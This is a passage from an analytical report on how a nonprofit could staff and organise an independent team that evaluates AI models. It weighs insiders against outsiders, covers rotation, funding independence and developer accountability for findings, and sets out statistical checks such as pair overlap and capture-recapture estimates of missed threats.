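The first three outsiders bring most of the benefit. They cost the team 0.2 type A flaws and gain it 14.4 of type B, so they are worth having unless a type A flaw does about 80 times as much harm. Even if only 10 flaws in 100 were type B, the team with three outsiders would find 97.2 and the ten insiders 93.9. (With a team of four, the insiders had the edge in that case.)

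But these figures apply only if all ten people search for everything. If they split into pairs covering five areas, replacing one insider in a pair with an outsider finds about half a flaw more per 100. A sensible compromise is to have everybody help list the threats, which is fairly quick, and then divide the technical testing by skill.

The nonprofit has five other decisions to make, and the evidence for most of them comes from a long way outside AI:

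| Decision | Weakness it addresses | Best evidence | Distance from AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate some members | Too much familiarity with one developer | Medical device inspections | Far: physical plants and fixed rules | Time spent learning |
| Recruit hackers and domain experts | Harms that AI researchers wouldn't recognize | SecureBio's tests and the Asia-Pacific exercise | Near, but with no staff for comparison | Technical help for the recruits |
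| List threats separately before discussion | Groups dwell on what everyone knows | Hidden-profile experiments | Far: mostly invented problems | About 20 person-days |
| Find a payer other than the developer | Pressure to please the developer | The Gujarat trial | Far in subject, close in incentives | Another source of money |
| Name someone to answer each finding | Warnings that nobody follows up | The aviation red team | Far: the history of one agency | A senior person's time |

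**Rotation.** Seven permanent members and three one-year places would be a reasonable start. If newcomers had a 15 percent advantage in finding problems, losing 13 percent of their time to training would cancel it out. A month of training would take up 8 percent of a one-year place, but 17 percent of a six-month one. Permanent members can get some of the same benefit by switching developers, so that whoever led the tests of OpenAI's last model takes Anthropic's next one. One person who tested the previous model should stay to compare it with the new one, as SecureBio was able to do.

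**Hackers or domain experts.** One of the three places could go to a hacker who knows about fraud and abuse, and another to a biosecurity specialist. Developers already worry about computer attacks and biological weapons, so these two will probably find new examples of known threats more often than new kinds of threat. The third place should go to someone from a field developers don't already worry about, such as a pharmacist or a payroll manager. The nonprofit can't know which field to choose, so it might as well draw one at random each year from a long list of occupations. This place will probably be the least productive in most years, but it is the only one aimed at type C flaws, which nobody on the team would otherwise recognize.

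Each member could spend two days separately listing threats before the first meeting. If the chair then goes through every list, even a threat that only one person thought of will come up. The hidden-profile experiments can't show whether the group would take such a threat seriously, so the chair should ask for a reason before anyone deletes it.

A foundation or a government could pay for the evaluation team, but a government has its own interests. By November 2026 the US centre for AI safety, since renamed, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people thought this might bring the centre more money, while critics feared it would soften the centre's findings. Two funders with different interests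 might be safer than one, but neither could stop a developer from turning the team away after a harsh report. Preventing that would require a law that stops developers from choosing their evaluators.

**A named senior person at the developer** should answer each finding in writing within, say, ten working days, stating whether the company has fixed it, accepts the risk or disputes it. The person has to work at the developer because only the developer can change the model. At two hours each, 60 findings would take three weeks of that person's time. The Illinois audits must assess whether a company has given senior staff responsibility for safety and the power to act, but the company doesn't have to answer each recommendation. The aviation case shows what can happen when nobody keeps track, though naming someone might not have been enough to prevent it.

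### How the team can check itself

The nonprofit can also use the separate lists to check whether its outsiders search differently. Once someone has removed the false alarms and merged the duplicates, it can calculate, for each pair of members, the share of their combined findings that both reported. Seven insiders and three outsiders make 21 pairs of insiders and 21 mixed pairs. At the rates in the example, two insiders share about 31 percent of their findings, and an insider and an outsider share about 13 percent. If the mixed pairs shared as much as the insider pairs, the outsiders would be looking in the same places as the insiders, despite their different CVs.

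With only ten people, a gap could easily arise by chance. There are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten, so the nonprofit can calculate the gap for each trio and see where the actual outsiders rank. If background made no difference, they would show the largest gap only once in 120 times. The outsiders also need real findings that nobody else reported, because a tester who finds very little will overlap little with the others too.

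The same lists give an estimate of how many threats the whole team has missed, using the capture–recapture formula. The nonprofit can divide the lists into two groups in different ways without doing any more testing:

| How the lists are divided | Estimated total | Coverage the team would infer |
|---|---|---|
| Two mixed groups of five | 93 | 97% |
| Seven insiders against three outsiders | 108 | 84% |
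| True figures | 100 | 90% |

As with the pairs of testers earlier, groups with similar skills make the team look better than it is, and groups divided by background make it look worse. The truth won't always fall between the two estimates, but if they were far apart, the nonprofit would have reason to distrust both. Both would still leave out every type C flaw.

### The case for one more skilled insider

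If the example team of seven insiders and three outsiders hired an eleventh person, it would find 2.9 more flaws with another outsider but only 0.6 more with another ordinary insider. A very good inside engineer, though, might also build tools that help everyone else search. Even if the engineer found no flaws, tools that raised everyone else's chance of finding each flaw by a fifth would help the team find 3.0 more, slightly above the outsider's 2.9.

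The engineer can also talk to the developer's staff in the terms they use, which may make the staff more likely to believe a warning. Engineers can turn a biologist's discovery into a test that runs on every later model. If AI systems do more of the searching, the team will also need people who can run those systems and spot when a result is an artefact of the test.

Security engineers are expensive to hire. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offered between $328,000 and $579,000 a year. Ten salaries in the middle of that range would total about $4.5 million, nearly half of the US centre's annual budget of $10 million. One such salary would pay for about 4,500 hours of specialists' time at $100 an hour, or 56 people for two weeks each. The British institute's advertisement mostly offered between £65,000 and £145,000, so one salary there would pay for far fewer visiting specialists.

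Fifty-six outsiders would cover many more occupations than one engineer, but someone would have to recruit them, teach them to use the model and check what they reported. A team with nobody who can retrain a model or automate a test should therefore hire the engineer first. If the team already has several such engineers, another is likely to add less, and the money would probably be better spent on outsiders, as long as the engineers have time to work with them.
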